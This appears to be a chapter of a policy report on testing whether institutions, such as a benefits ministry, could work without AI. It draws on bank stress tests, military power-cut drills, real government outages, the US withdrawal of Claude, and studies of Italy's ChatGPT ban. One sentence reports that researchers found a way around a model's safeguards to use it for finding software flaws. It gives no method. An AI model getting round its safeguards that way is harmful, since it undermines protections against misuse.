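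Ireland's central bank ran a much tougher test in March 2011. It hired an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, to use data on the banks' loans to estimate losses, and it reviewed the banks' funding separately. In its adverse scenario, house prices fell by more than 17 percent in 2011 and by almost 19 percent in 2012. The central bank ordered four Irish banks to raise €24 billion, nearly seven times the shortfall the European test had found across 91 banks eight months earlier. Conditions had worsened in between and the new capital targets were higher, so errors in the first test don't account for all of the difference.

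A new body, the European Banking Authority, made the next European test harder. Its scenario cut output by four percentage points instead of three. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that banks also had to allow for losses on government bonds they meant to keep, whereas the 2010 test had marked down only bonds held for trading. In July 2011, eight of the 90 banks with published results fell below a 5 percent threshold, based on a stricter definition of capital. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, ranked 13th out of 91, according to the European Court of Auditors. Less than three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to restructure it and to guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding.

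The new test still did not cover liquidity or the event investors feared most, default by a member state. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) explains that the scenario was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any such default. Supervisors would have found it awkward to publish a scenario in which governments broke that promise. Similarly, ministers who have assured the public that an AI supplier will never withdraw, or that an AI steward would always help with a handover, may refuse to approve a test that assumes otherwise.

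Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported the European Commission's argument that Dexia's pass did not discredit the stress test, because the market for government debt had deteriorated since July. This defence is weak, since a stress test is meant to cover deterioration, and the European Banking Authority had warned in its July report that the debt crisis might get worse. City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported that the Authority's chairman, Andrea Enria, conceded that "we did not manage to reassure markets", especially because of how the test had treated government debt.

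The tests did make banks safer in one way. The Authority counted the roughly €50 billion of capital that banks raised in the first four months of 2011. Without it, 20 banks would have fallen short instead of eight. After Dexia's rescue, the Authority told banks to reach a capital ratio of 9 percent by June 2012, which added more than €200 billion to their capital.

By 2016, the Authority had stopped labelling banks as passing or failing, but it still published their results. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland among worst performers in stress tests* reported that AIB's ratio would fall to 4.3 percent in the adverse scenario, and readers could judge that figure by their own standard. How severe the scenario should be was still open to dispute. Auditors later found that the shocks in the 2018 test were milder than those of the 2008 crisis, according to EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test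 too feeble*.

### Impact tolerances

Bank stress tests measure whether a firm would stay solvent. British regulators also want to know whether its customers could still make payments or claim on their insurance if a computer system failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* sets out what the regulator has expected of British banks and insurers since March 2022.

Each firm lists its important business services, which are services it provides to outsiders that, if disrupted, could threaten the firm or, for larger firms, the country's financial stability. Insurers must also consider their policyholders. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it judges acceptable. The tolerance must include a time limit, such as 24 hours, and may include a minimum volume, such as a share of normal transactions. The firm then maps what each service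 depends on and tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Its board must approve the list and the tolerances.

Firms must set tolerances on the assumption that a disruption will happen, without considering its cause or likelihood. That rule would be useful in a ministry, where officials might otherwise accept a weak standard because they think voters are unlikely to refuse renewal. Tolerances also have to hold at the busiest times, so a benefits ministry would need a standard that it could meet in a recession.

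A service can breach its tolerance while still running, because the regulator does not count it as within tolerance if its data are too unreliable. The regulator also accepts that suspending such a service may sometimes do less harm than running it. Shelby proposes extending this to AI by setting a tolerance for wrong answers as well as for downtime. A firm would regularly test the AI on cases with known answers and switch to its fallback when accuracy dropped below a fixed level. The same accuracy limit should apply to staff after the switch, since a ministry could otherwise keep its queue short by approving everything.

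Two features of the British rules would need to change before a government used them to test whether a ministry can work without AI. The rules do not count internal functions as important services in their own right, although firms must include any that an outside service depends on. Working out the cost of a new benefit rule has no outside customer, yet it is one of the main things people would need to take back from a steward. The regulator also accepts that firms may be unable to cope with some extreme events, such as a loss of power or telecommunications. If ministers treated the loss of all AI as such an event, the ministry would not have to show that it could cope without AI, which is the result voters need.

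The rules allow firms to test on paper, in simulations or on live systems, but a test should not materially risk causing a disruption. Firms should also try scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance, because this shows where the service fails. They can most easily do both by running the harshest tests on paper. A benefits ministry could simulate a doubling of claims, but it would still need a live test to find out how fast its staff work.

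### Cutting the power for real

The US military runs live tests of this kind for electricity. In a Black Start exercise, organisers cut the outside power to a base before anyone turns on its backup generators. US law, as set out by FindLaw, requires each military department to do this at at least five bases a year and limits each exercise to five days. Early exercises cost between $250,000 and $500,000 each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019).

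These exercises have exposed faults that routine checks had missed. Some bases had tested their generators every month by running them for a few minutes, but had never disconnected the outside supply. Gest (2025) explains in *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* that it is hard to tell from such a check which parts of a building have backup power.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the exercises, has run them at 33 bases. MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* describes old batteries that ran down before the generators took over, shutting off phones and computers. Some computer rooms kept their power but overheated because their air conditioning wasn't connected to the generators. At one base a fire-suppression system went off by accident and filled a hangar with foam. Robert McMahon, then the Pentagon official responsible for bases,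 said the most important lesson was the gap between what senior leaders had expected and "what actually occurred".

Some of the effects had little to do with electrical equipment. Gest reports that childcare centres had to close, so soldiers might have to leave their posts to collect their children. A ministry's planners could overlook similar connections. For example, caseworkers might be able to decide claims without AI but be unable to start work because an AI assigns their shifts.

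On 1 April 2026, Camp Humphreys, an American base in South Korea, held an eight-hour Black Start exercise. Teams cut the power to selected buildings, and some staff moved elsewhere to keep working. The base exempted family housing, barracks, shops and some welfare facilities, including its childcare centre. The organisers had spent weeks preparing, and the team leader told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that it "wasn't a graded exercise".

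The exemptions were humane and the law permits most of them, but they limited what the base could learn. Because the childcare centre stayed open, the base could not find out how many people would have left work to look after children. The power cut also lasted only eight hours. That is long enough to test whether generators start, but it puts much less strain on fuel supplies and staff than the three-day exercise described in the Texas Military Department's *Powering Through the Dark*.

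People can also work around a shutdown. During an eight-hour power outage exercise at Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, staff in some areas teleworked, according to DVIDS's *Fort McCoy holds Black Start exercise*. Teleworking is a sensible response to a local power failure, but it works only because other places still have electricity. In a ministry, the equivalent would be a caseworker who loses the office AI and opens a chatbot at home.

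Singapore's Exercise SG Ready involves far more organisations but cuts off much less. More than 800 organisations signed up for two weeks of activities in February 2025, according to the defence ministry's notice *Exercise SG Ready 2025* (MINDEF, 2025). More than 20 prominent buildings were to turn off their facade lights. Train operators planned to simulate power failures at two stations outside operating hours, including an evacuation of 300 volunteers along the tracks between 1:00 and 3:30 a.m. Organisations could also hold their own tabletop exercises with a kit from the ministry.

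The 2026 exercise added degraded digital connectivity. The business events described in MINDEF's *Businesses and Financial Institutions Strengthen Continuity Plans Against Power and Digital Disruptions* (2026) were discussions, one with 78 companies and another with 13 investment firms. Singapore aims to get a whole society to think about disruption, and an exercise that harms nobody is easier to repeat every year. But turning off a building's decorative lights shows almost nothing about whether the people inside could work in the dark.

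### A test for a benefits ministry

No government appears to have published the results of a test that switched off AI in a working department. The closest event was President Trump's 2026 order that US agencies stop using the AI company Anthropic's tools. About 100 Treasury engineers moved to other companies' AI, a spokesman said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. This showed that the Treasury could replace one supplier, but not what its engineers could do without any AI.

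A benefits ministry could set standards in advance, as bank supervisors do, and actually cut the supply, as the army does. Suppose a national ministry, larger than the one in earlier examples, receives 10,000 new claims a day and can decide up to 11,000 a day with AI. It plans to remove all its AI for 14 days.

The organisers first choose the services to test. New claims are the obvious choice, but the test should also cover payments to existing claimants, appeals and at least one change to the rules. If a small change to a benefit rate is already due, the organisers can schedule the test to coincide with it. Staff would then have to work out the cost of the change, write the instructions and apply them without AI.

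Next, ministers set and publish the tolerances. The numbers below are illustrative, but the ministry needs a number in every row before the test starts.

| Service | Tolerance | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to existing claimants | No payment more than one day late | Late and incorrect payments |
| New claims | Nobody waits more than six weeks | Claims decided per day, and hours worked |
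| Accuracy of new decisions | No more than 5 percent wrong | Errors in a random sample |
| Appeals | A decision within eight weeks | Appeals from the test period, and how many succeed |
| A change to a benefit rate | Correct instructions within five days | Time taken, and errors in the instructions |

The ministry then has to find where it uses AI. It should already have a register of the systems behind each service, but registers are often incomplete. Like Singapore's drills in closed stations, a one-hour AI shutdown on a Sunday night would affect few people, and it would reveal some of what is missing from the register.

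A ministry doesn't need a live test for a service that has no staff to take over from the AI. It should record an unaided capacity of zero and leave the AI running, because switching it off would endanger people only to confirm what is already clear from the staffing list. The US Energy Department's incident-reporting tool, mentioned earlier, may support such a service. According to FedScoop, the department's inventory gave no information about how it managed the risks.

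To cut access, the ministry must close the staff's chatbot accounts, disable AI features in office software, get suppliers to turn off the models inside their products and block outside AI services on its network. Staff keep their ordinary databases and calculators. The organisers should also remove anything the AI prepared in advance, such as a ranked list of the next day's claims. Otherwise, the office could get through the first day on that work.

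Speed is the easiest result to record. For accuracy, experienced officials should decide a random sample of the claims again without seeing the first decision. If the true error rate is around 5 percent, measuring it to within about one percentage point takes

*1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825*

claims. At 6,000 decisions a day, staff would make 84,000 in the fortnight, so the reviewers would need to check about one in 46. They should do the same for claims decided with AI just before the test, since the ministry may already have been making many mistakes.

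Appeals take longer to measure. A claimant may need weeks to notice a mistake and challenge it, so the organisers should follow the test claims for several months before they publish a final result. A low number of appeals doesn't prove the decisions were right, because people who were overpaid have no reason to appeal.

Observers should also write down every workaround. Some show that staff can manage without AI, such as when a team builds a good spreadsheet on the second day, while others hide continued dependence on it. If staff decide 6,000 claims a day but use chatbots on their own phones for 900 of them, the ministry has demonstrated at most 5,100 unaided decisions a day. The ministry should promise not to punish staff for workarounds, because they will report them honestly only if it does, and it needs to know which tasks they used their phones for.

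The ministry has to protect claimants during the test. People in urgent need should go to a separate team that keeps its AI. Anyone who waits longer than a few days should get a provisional payment and be allowed to keep any overpayment. Refusals should take effect only after a reviewer outside the test has checked them. The organisers also need a rule for stopping early, such as a certain number of missed payments to existing claimants, and they should record an early stop as a failure.

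Each protection makes the test less complete. Urgent cases, for instance, are often the most difficult, and excluding them means the staff under test never see them. The organisers can partly make up for this by later giving those staff anonymised copies of the urgent files, with the same deadlines. This would show whether staff could decide the cases, but not how they would have behaved with a desperate person waiting for the answer.

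### What two weeks can measure

Suppose the staff decide 6,000 claims a day without AI. The ministry receives 10,000, so the queue grows by 4,000 a day, and after 14 days

*14 × (10,000 − 6,000) = 56,000*

people are waiting. When the AI returns, the ministry can decide 11,000 claims a day. It needs 10,000 of those decisions for new arrivals, which leaves 1,000 a day for the backlog, so the queue takes 56 days to clear. A two-week test therefore disrupts the ministry for ten weeks.

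The result would still look good. If staff take claims in the order they arrive, nobody waits longer than about 5.6 days, far below the tolerance of six weeks. But the ministry could not have failed that standard in two weeks. Even if staff had decided no claims at all, the longest wait would have been 14 days. A ministry with no capacity to work without AI would therefore pass a two-week test judged by waiting times alone.

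The organisers can use the rate of 6,000 claims a day to work out what would happen in a longer test. By day 105, staff would be deciding claims that had arrived on day 63, so those claimants would have waited six weeks. The ministry could therefore keep waits tolerable for about three and a half months, if staff could keep up the pace.

Staff may not be able to keep up 6,000 decisions a day. People can work late and cancel their holidays for a fortnight, especially when they know when it will end. If staff worked 20 percent longer than usual to reach 6,000, their normal rate would be only 5,000. The queue would then grow by 5,000 a day instead of 4,000, and waits would reach six weeks after 84 days. The organisers should therefore record hours worked, postponed training and neglected tasks as well as the number of decisions.

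A short test measures how long the ministry could keep working until its AI came back, but if voters refuse renewal, the AI won't come back. If 10,000 claims arrive each day and the ministry decides 6,000, the backlog will reach 1.46 million claims after a year. To govern permanently without AI, the ministry must be able to decide at least as many claims as it receives.

To reach 10,000 decisions a day, the ministry could employ two-thirds more caseworkers or simplify the rules until each claim took 40 percent less time. The queue would then stop growing, but it would shrink only if the ministry could decide more than 10,000 claims a day. If capacity rose steadily from 6,000 to 10,000 decisions a day over 200 days, the ministry would have a backlog of 400,000 claims by the end.

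A ministry that fails to keep up with demand during the fortnight may still be able to manage a refusal if it has time to hire and train people, as in the earlier example of permanent removal. Its work rate in the live test is the starting rate for calculating how early it would have to begin hiring and training.

### Realism and harm

The fortnight would make claimants wait almost 2 million extra days in total. About 700,000 people would claim during the ten weeks of disruption, so the average delay would be 2.8 days. Many would hardly notice, but someone with no savings and rent due on Friday would, which is why the provisional payments matter more than the average delay.

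The ministry could avoid delaying payments by running a shadow test, in which staff decide copies of claims without AI while the normal system handles the originals. This would be a good way to measure accuracy, but a poor way to find out whether the ministry could keep working under pressure, because staff would know that their decisions had no consequences and no angry claimants would phone to interrupt them.

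The ministry could also remove AI from only some offices, say a randomly chosen fifth. These offices would receive 2,000 claims a day and decide 1,200, leaving 800 undecided. The other offices would receive 8,000 and could decide 8,800 with AI, just enough to take on the extra claims. The ministry would therefore keep up with demand and could run the test for six months instead of two weeks.

In practice, a fifth of the offices is too many, because a few absences in the others would create a backlog. With a tenth, the shortfall would be 400 claims a day, and the other offices could take on 900. The longer period would show whether staff tire, whether they get faster with practice and how many of their decisions are overturned on appeal. The ministry could also compare these offices with similar ones that kept their AI, so it would not mistake a seasonal rise in difficult claims for an effect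 of the test.

But a test of some offices leaves out the centre of the ministry. There is only one payment system, one legal department and one minister, and they would still have their AI. Staff who can send surplus claims elsewhere also never have to decide whose claim should wait. The ministry would still need to switch off AI everywhere at once, if only for a day or two. That would reveal missing connections between departments, like the unconnected air conditioning on American bases, and create a much smaller backlog than a fortnight without AI. One day without it would leave a backlog of 4,000 claims, which the ministry could clear in four more days.

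A whole-ministry test lasting weeks becomes easier to justify as a vote on renewing a steward's mandate approaches, because a mistake about the ministry's capacity could then leave millions of people without money for months. When nobody is thinking of ending the ministry's use of AI, it is hard to justify 2 million days of waiting for more precise knowledge. Even before a vote, the ministry should begin with shadow tests and small groups of offices, and stop there if they fail badly, since a larger test would only hurt more people to confirm the result.

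### How much repeated passes prove

One successful test might be luck, so a cautious government would repeat it. Suppose a ministry would fail some fixed share *p* of all such tests, and that each result is independent of the others. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains believable after a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

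*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For ten tests, 0.05 to the power of one-tenth is 0.741, so *p* is 0.259. A ministry that fails about 26 percent of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about one time in twenty. Ten clean passes therefore rule out a failure rate above 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 20 percent.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95 percent confidence |
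|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Getting below 5 percent takes 59 passes. If each test lasts 14 days and the backlog takes another 56 to clear, that would take more than 11 years. By the end, many of the staff who passed the first test would have left, and the ministry would probably have different rules and different AI, so the early results would no longer apply to it.

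Testing many offices on the same day would save time, but the results would not be independent, because the offices share a central payment system. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance on any given day that this system cannot run without AI, and that otherwise every office copes. If the ministry tests 60 offices on the same day, it tests the payment system only once, so there is a 90 percent chance that all 60 will pass. In 60 independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, the chance that all 60 would pass is less than 1 in 500.

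Repeated tests in the same ministry aren't independent, because the same people take part each time and remember what went wrong. If the ministry always chooses a quiet month, no number of passes will show whether it could cope in a recession. Repairs between tests make the ministry stronger, which is the best reason to run the tests, but they also mean that passes from before and after a repair can't simply be counted together.

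The 2010 stress test of European banks had the same weakness on a larger scale. Eighty-four banks passed, but they all faced the same scenario, so their passes were not 84 separate pieces of evidence that they could survive a crisis. The scenario also did not directly test whether any of them would run out of cash.

A ministry would learn more from varied tests than from repeating the same one. It could run one test at the busiest time of year, another in which a supplier's model gives wrong answers before it stops, and a third in which the legislature changes a benefit in the first week. Each test could expose a fault that the others could not, though no simple formula converts the results of such different tests into a failure rate. After each test, the ministry could publish the number of claims decided, the errors and the hours worked, so that people could judge whether its capacity to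 work without AI was growing or shrinking.

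## What real outages and withdrawals have shown

An accidental outage can serve as a natural experiment, meaning an event that works like a trial although no researcher arranged it. Staff know that a planned switch-off test is coming and usually know when it will end, but in an accidental outage they haven't rehearsed and aren't performing for an examiner. Because nobody has decided what to measure, most outages leave good records about servers but poor ones about people.

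### Governments that lost their computers

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a battery fire at South Korea's state data centre in Daejeon stopped 647 government systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Administrative System Recovery Rate at 7.3%*. The fire directly damaged 96 of them. Operators shut down the other 551 as a precaution after the air conditioning failed.

The government took two weeks to work out how many systems the fire had affected. It raised its count to 674 and then, on 9 October, to 709, of which 193 were running again, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. By 28 October it had restored 564, according to Asia Business Daily's *79.5% of National Information Systems Restored* (2025), so 145 were still down after a month. Since the government miscounted the systems in its own data centre, a ministry is unlikely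 to get a complete register of the AI inside its suppliers' products.

Staff kept some services going by hand. Travellers to South Korea enter their address on an electronic arrival card. When the fire made this impossible, immigration officers checked and entered the addresses at the counter, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). This lasted only about three days.

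South Korea's national system for reporting infectious diseases was down for 32 days. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency had doctors phone a hotline about the most dangerous diseases. Within a day, it also set up forms on a commercial website for most of the others. Hospitals phoned or faxed their cases to local health centres, whose staff typed the essential details into the forms. The forms recorded 3,913 cases, about 95 percent of the 4,098 that the restored database eventually held for the same diseases and period. For whooping cough, they recorded 84 of 98. Laboratories probably confirmed some of the missing cases later.

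The agency did well partly because it accepted less detail about each case. But its staff mostly replaced government software with commercial software, so the result is weak evidence about working on paper. Nobody formally measured how much slower the reporting became.

On 18 April 2022, criminals attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. They disabled the ministry's tax and customs systems and targeted 27 public institutions in all, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. The customs system did not reopen until 24 June, according to the accounting firm EY (2022). The tax system had returned weeks earlier, according to QCostarica's *TICA platform remains down two months after Conti cyberattack*.

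What happened in those weeks varied by function:

| Function | What happened without the usual system |
|---|---|
| Tax collection | The government extended payment deadlines |
| Public salaries | Automatic payments stopped, and civil servants had to apply by email or on paper |
| Customs | Officers followed contingency procedures, and later a temporary system |

SC Magazine's *Conti ransomware claims attack on Costa Rica* reports the extended deadlines, and Reed (2022) describes the salary applications. Tax collection was the easiest to protect because a government can collect the money later. Importers and employees with rent to pay couldn't wait as easily. *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*, by the consultancy Asero, describes bottlenecks throughout the public sector as officials turned to pen and paper.

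Customs had a plan, and the authorities announced that the service would follow it "according to the established procedures", The Tico Times reported. But the head of the national chamber of industries soon said that the attack had paralysed international trade, according to FreshPlaza's *Cyberattack hits Costa Rican finance ministry*. The customs directorate then issued a series of circulars explaining how goods should enter the country, travel from port to warehouse and be unloaded, according to the law firm BLP.

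The circulars may mean that officers no longer knew how to clear goods by hand, or only that the directorate wanted everyone to do it the same way. Nobody appears to have recorded which officers already knew the old procedure and which learned it from the circulars. This would be the most useful fact for measuring unaided capacity, and a short questionnaire in May 2022 could have collected it.

Losing all computing is harsher than losing AI, because a ministry without AI would still have its databases, spreadsheets and email. But it is easier in one respect, because officials had made most of the customs judgements themselves and used software to store the records. An officer without a computer could still recognise a suspicious shipment. After twenty years of government by an AI steward, officials might still have every file but not know what to decide. So a ministry that coped with a fire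 or a cyberattack hasn't shown that it could cope without AI.

### The order to drop Claude

The US government's break with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to a loss of AI itself. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

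Most civilian agencies switched to another company's AI. The health department, HHS, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, cut off their access within days but let them keep ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. The Treasury said its engineers' migration had "proceeded easily". The government's personnel office had barely begun to use Claude and expected no effect on its work.

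The State Department switched its chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than that of the Claude model it replaced. Thousands of employees used StateChat to summarise, draft and translate, so the department could have measured how much a weaker model slowed them down. It doesn't appear to have published any such measurement.

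None of these agencies is known to have asked a whole office to work with no AI, so the switch did not test how well their staff could work without it. It did test whether their AI inventories recorded the tools they used. FedScoop checked the inventories of 20 agencies, and about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's did not mention Claude, although its engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's products. HHS switched Claude off before telling its divisions to work out what depended on it.

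The best glimpse of people working without AI comes from the Pentagon. In March, an official there said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). This shows that some staff could still do those tasks, but the official did not say how long the searches took or how often they missed something, which a test would need to measure.

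Many users also expected Claude to come back, so they had little reason to relearn how to work without it. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" its replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. For civilian staff, this expectation was reasonable. In late March, a judge blocked the government-wide ban, and employees at HHS and elsewhere regained access to Claude and their old conversations, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*.

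### An announced removal and a real one

The Pentagon took much longer than civilian agencies to remove Claude, and accounts conflict about when it finished. Its deadline was late August, but on 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is a Palantir-run system that the military uses to organise intelligence and identify possible targets.

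In October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several also described Claude as part of Maven. The report does not quite establish that Claude was still running inside Maven that week, so Michael may have been right about Maven while other uses continued. But his account is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who said Claude was still in wide use.

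Michael had reason to describe the transition as smooth, and the BBC's sources included contractors who may have preferred Claude. Either way, the department missed its own deadline by more than a month, even though its head had ordered the removal and rival models were available. The order had come one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a bad time to replace a tool that analysts considered critical.

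Voters who refused to renew an AI steward's mandate could face a similar delay if officials preferred the steward or were dealing with a crisis. Anyone measuring how well an institution works without AI should also check network records to confirm that the AI is no longer in use. If Claude was still answering questions at the Pentagon in September, the Pentagon's performance that month depended partly on Claude.

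Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon needed several models, not that its staff should be able to work without one. At the conference where he spoke, another official said that staff had to run any product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

### Eighteen days without two new models

Anthropic's customers had less warning in June. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to take both down for everyone at once, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to find software flaws. Fable 5 returned to general use on 30 June, but Mythos 5 went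 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

We can learn almost nothing from the suspension about how well people work without AI, because Anthropic had released the models only days earlier and few offices could have come to depend on them. It is more useful as a scenario for exercises. A planner who had proposed in May that a government order would make a leading model unavailable worldwide overnight might have struggled to get the idea accepted. In the same month as the suspension, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the government had approved. Two suppliers can therefore become unavailable for related reasons, which weakens the case for treating a second supplier as an independent backup.

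### Italy's ban and other interruptions

Researchers have measured people's output during several interruptions to chatbot access. The longest was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Experienced Italians' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced Italians were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

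In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over four months, using a sample of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found, by contrast, that losing ChatGPT cut Italians' output by 6.4 percent and that novices' output depended on it most. Italians also took up new programming languages less often.

The longer study is the better guide to sustained work, since programmers can spend four days finishing what they have already started. The choice of measure also matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported as its headline result that programmers who belonged to an organisation were 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two days. Total activity in that group didn't change. An agency could likewise report the same outage as a disaster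 or a normal week, depending on whether it counted finished cases or all activity.

The sample of 88,022 is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the ban happened only once, in one country. Anything else that changed for Italian programmers that April could look like an effect of losing ChatGPT.

Italians also still had access to other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant and rival chatbots, and some apparently got around the ban with software that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such substitution and concluded that it made little difference. A more serious limit of the study is that ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Nearly everyone in the study had learned to program without it, so the 6 percent loss reflects how well people return to recent habits. Programmers who have never worked without AI might lose far more.

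*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firm. Because both groups covered the same firm, differences between firms can't explain the gap.

Shorter outages have also had visible effects. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Vince Chong, describes a study of eight ChatGPT outages in 2023 that lasted between 18 minutes and four hours. Trading in American shares fell by roughly 10 percent, starting about half an hour into an outage. The fall was sharper for companies with news that day, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. But it doesn't show that investors were less competent without ChatGPT, because those who expected it back that afternoon could wait.

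*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in South Korea in which ten heavy chatbot users, six of them students, were asked to go four working days without chatbots and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and some settled for worse writing. They often underestimated how long work would take. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due. METR found the same reluctance to work without AI among software developers. The withdrawal was planned and the sample was tiny, but the study identifies postponed work and lower quality as effects that a count of completed tasks would miss.

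The most encouraging result comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. During unexpected outages, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than before they got it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* treats this as evidence against deskilling. The result is better evidence about skill than the trading studies because it compares people's work without AI before and after they had used the assistant. However, these agents still conducted every conversation themselves, so they got much more practice than a caseworker who only approves an AI's decisions.

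### What to record next time

Most agencies that use chatbots will face another outage soon. In the first quarter of 2026, users sent about 315,000 reports of trouble with Claude to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. An agency should write its log sheet now, because staff are unlikely to design a good one during an outage.

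An outage log should start with when the AI failed, when somebody noticed, and what managers told staff about when it would return. Staff who expect it back in an hour will postpone difficult work, so the first hours of an outage are weak evidence of how they would handle a long one. The log should also list any AI that people could still use, including on their own phones. For each fallback procedure, it should record who had used it before and who was reading it for the first time. Costa Rica's records lack this information.

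The agency then needs to know which work got done. Suppose the national benefits ministry described earlier, which receives 10,000 claims a day, loses its AI for two days. Its 1,500 caseworkers put in 24,000 hours and decide 21,000 claims.

| Claims decided during the outage | Number | Hours per claim | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already assessed by the AI before it failed | 6,000 | 0.5 | 3,000 |
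| Simple | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 |
| Complicated | 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 |
| All | 21,000 | – | 24,000 |

That is 10,500 decisions a day, enough to keep up, but it overstates what the ministry can do without AI. The AI had already done most of the work on 6,000 of the claims, and staff had sensibly chosen easy ones from the rest. If half of all claims are normally complicated, the average claim takes two hours without AI, so 24,000 hours are enough for only 12,000 claims, or 6,000 a day. The ministry can calculate this only if its log separates the three kinds of claim and the hours spent on each.

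The ministry should also mark every decision made during the outage so it can later check a sample for accuracy, as it would after a switch-off test. It should list the tasks that staff postpone and track them until they are finished, because postponing work can make poor performance over the two days look normal.

An agency can set up a comparison group in advance by randomly assigning its offices to one of two AI suppliers. When one supplier fails, the unaffected offices show what would have happened without the failure, as French programmers did during Italy's ban. The affected offices would have to stay off the other supplier's AI for a few hours, because otherwise the agency would learn only that it can switch suppliers.

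## How readiness tests become theatre

Unlike an accidental outage, a scheduled drill gives officials weeks to prepare. If their budgets or promotions depend on the result, they may prepare for the drill rather than for losing AI. The drill then becomes theatre, making the institution look ready without providing evidence that it is. The worst outcome is passing an institution that could not cope without AI, because voters might rely on that result when they refuse to renew an AI steward's mandate.

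### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A ministry's drill score is a proxy for its ability to work without AI, which nobody can observe directly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a score can stop tracking ability once people try to raise it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from luck. Any score combines ability with chance, so a minister who picks the highest-scoring offices also picks the luckiest. Suppose a ministry's offices can decide an average of 12 claims per caseworker per week without AI, with a standard deviation of 3. Luck in a one-week drill, such as an easy batch of claims, also has a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true rate at an office that scores 18 is

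*12 + 3² / (3² + 3²) × (18 − 12) = 15*

A high score on a readiness test can partly reflect luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this kind of gap between a measure and its goal as seemingly the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how much luck matters can discount the scores. Retakes make the problem worse. A ministry that would pass only 20 percent of drills has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five, so it should have to publish every attempt.

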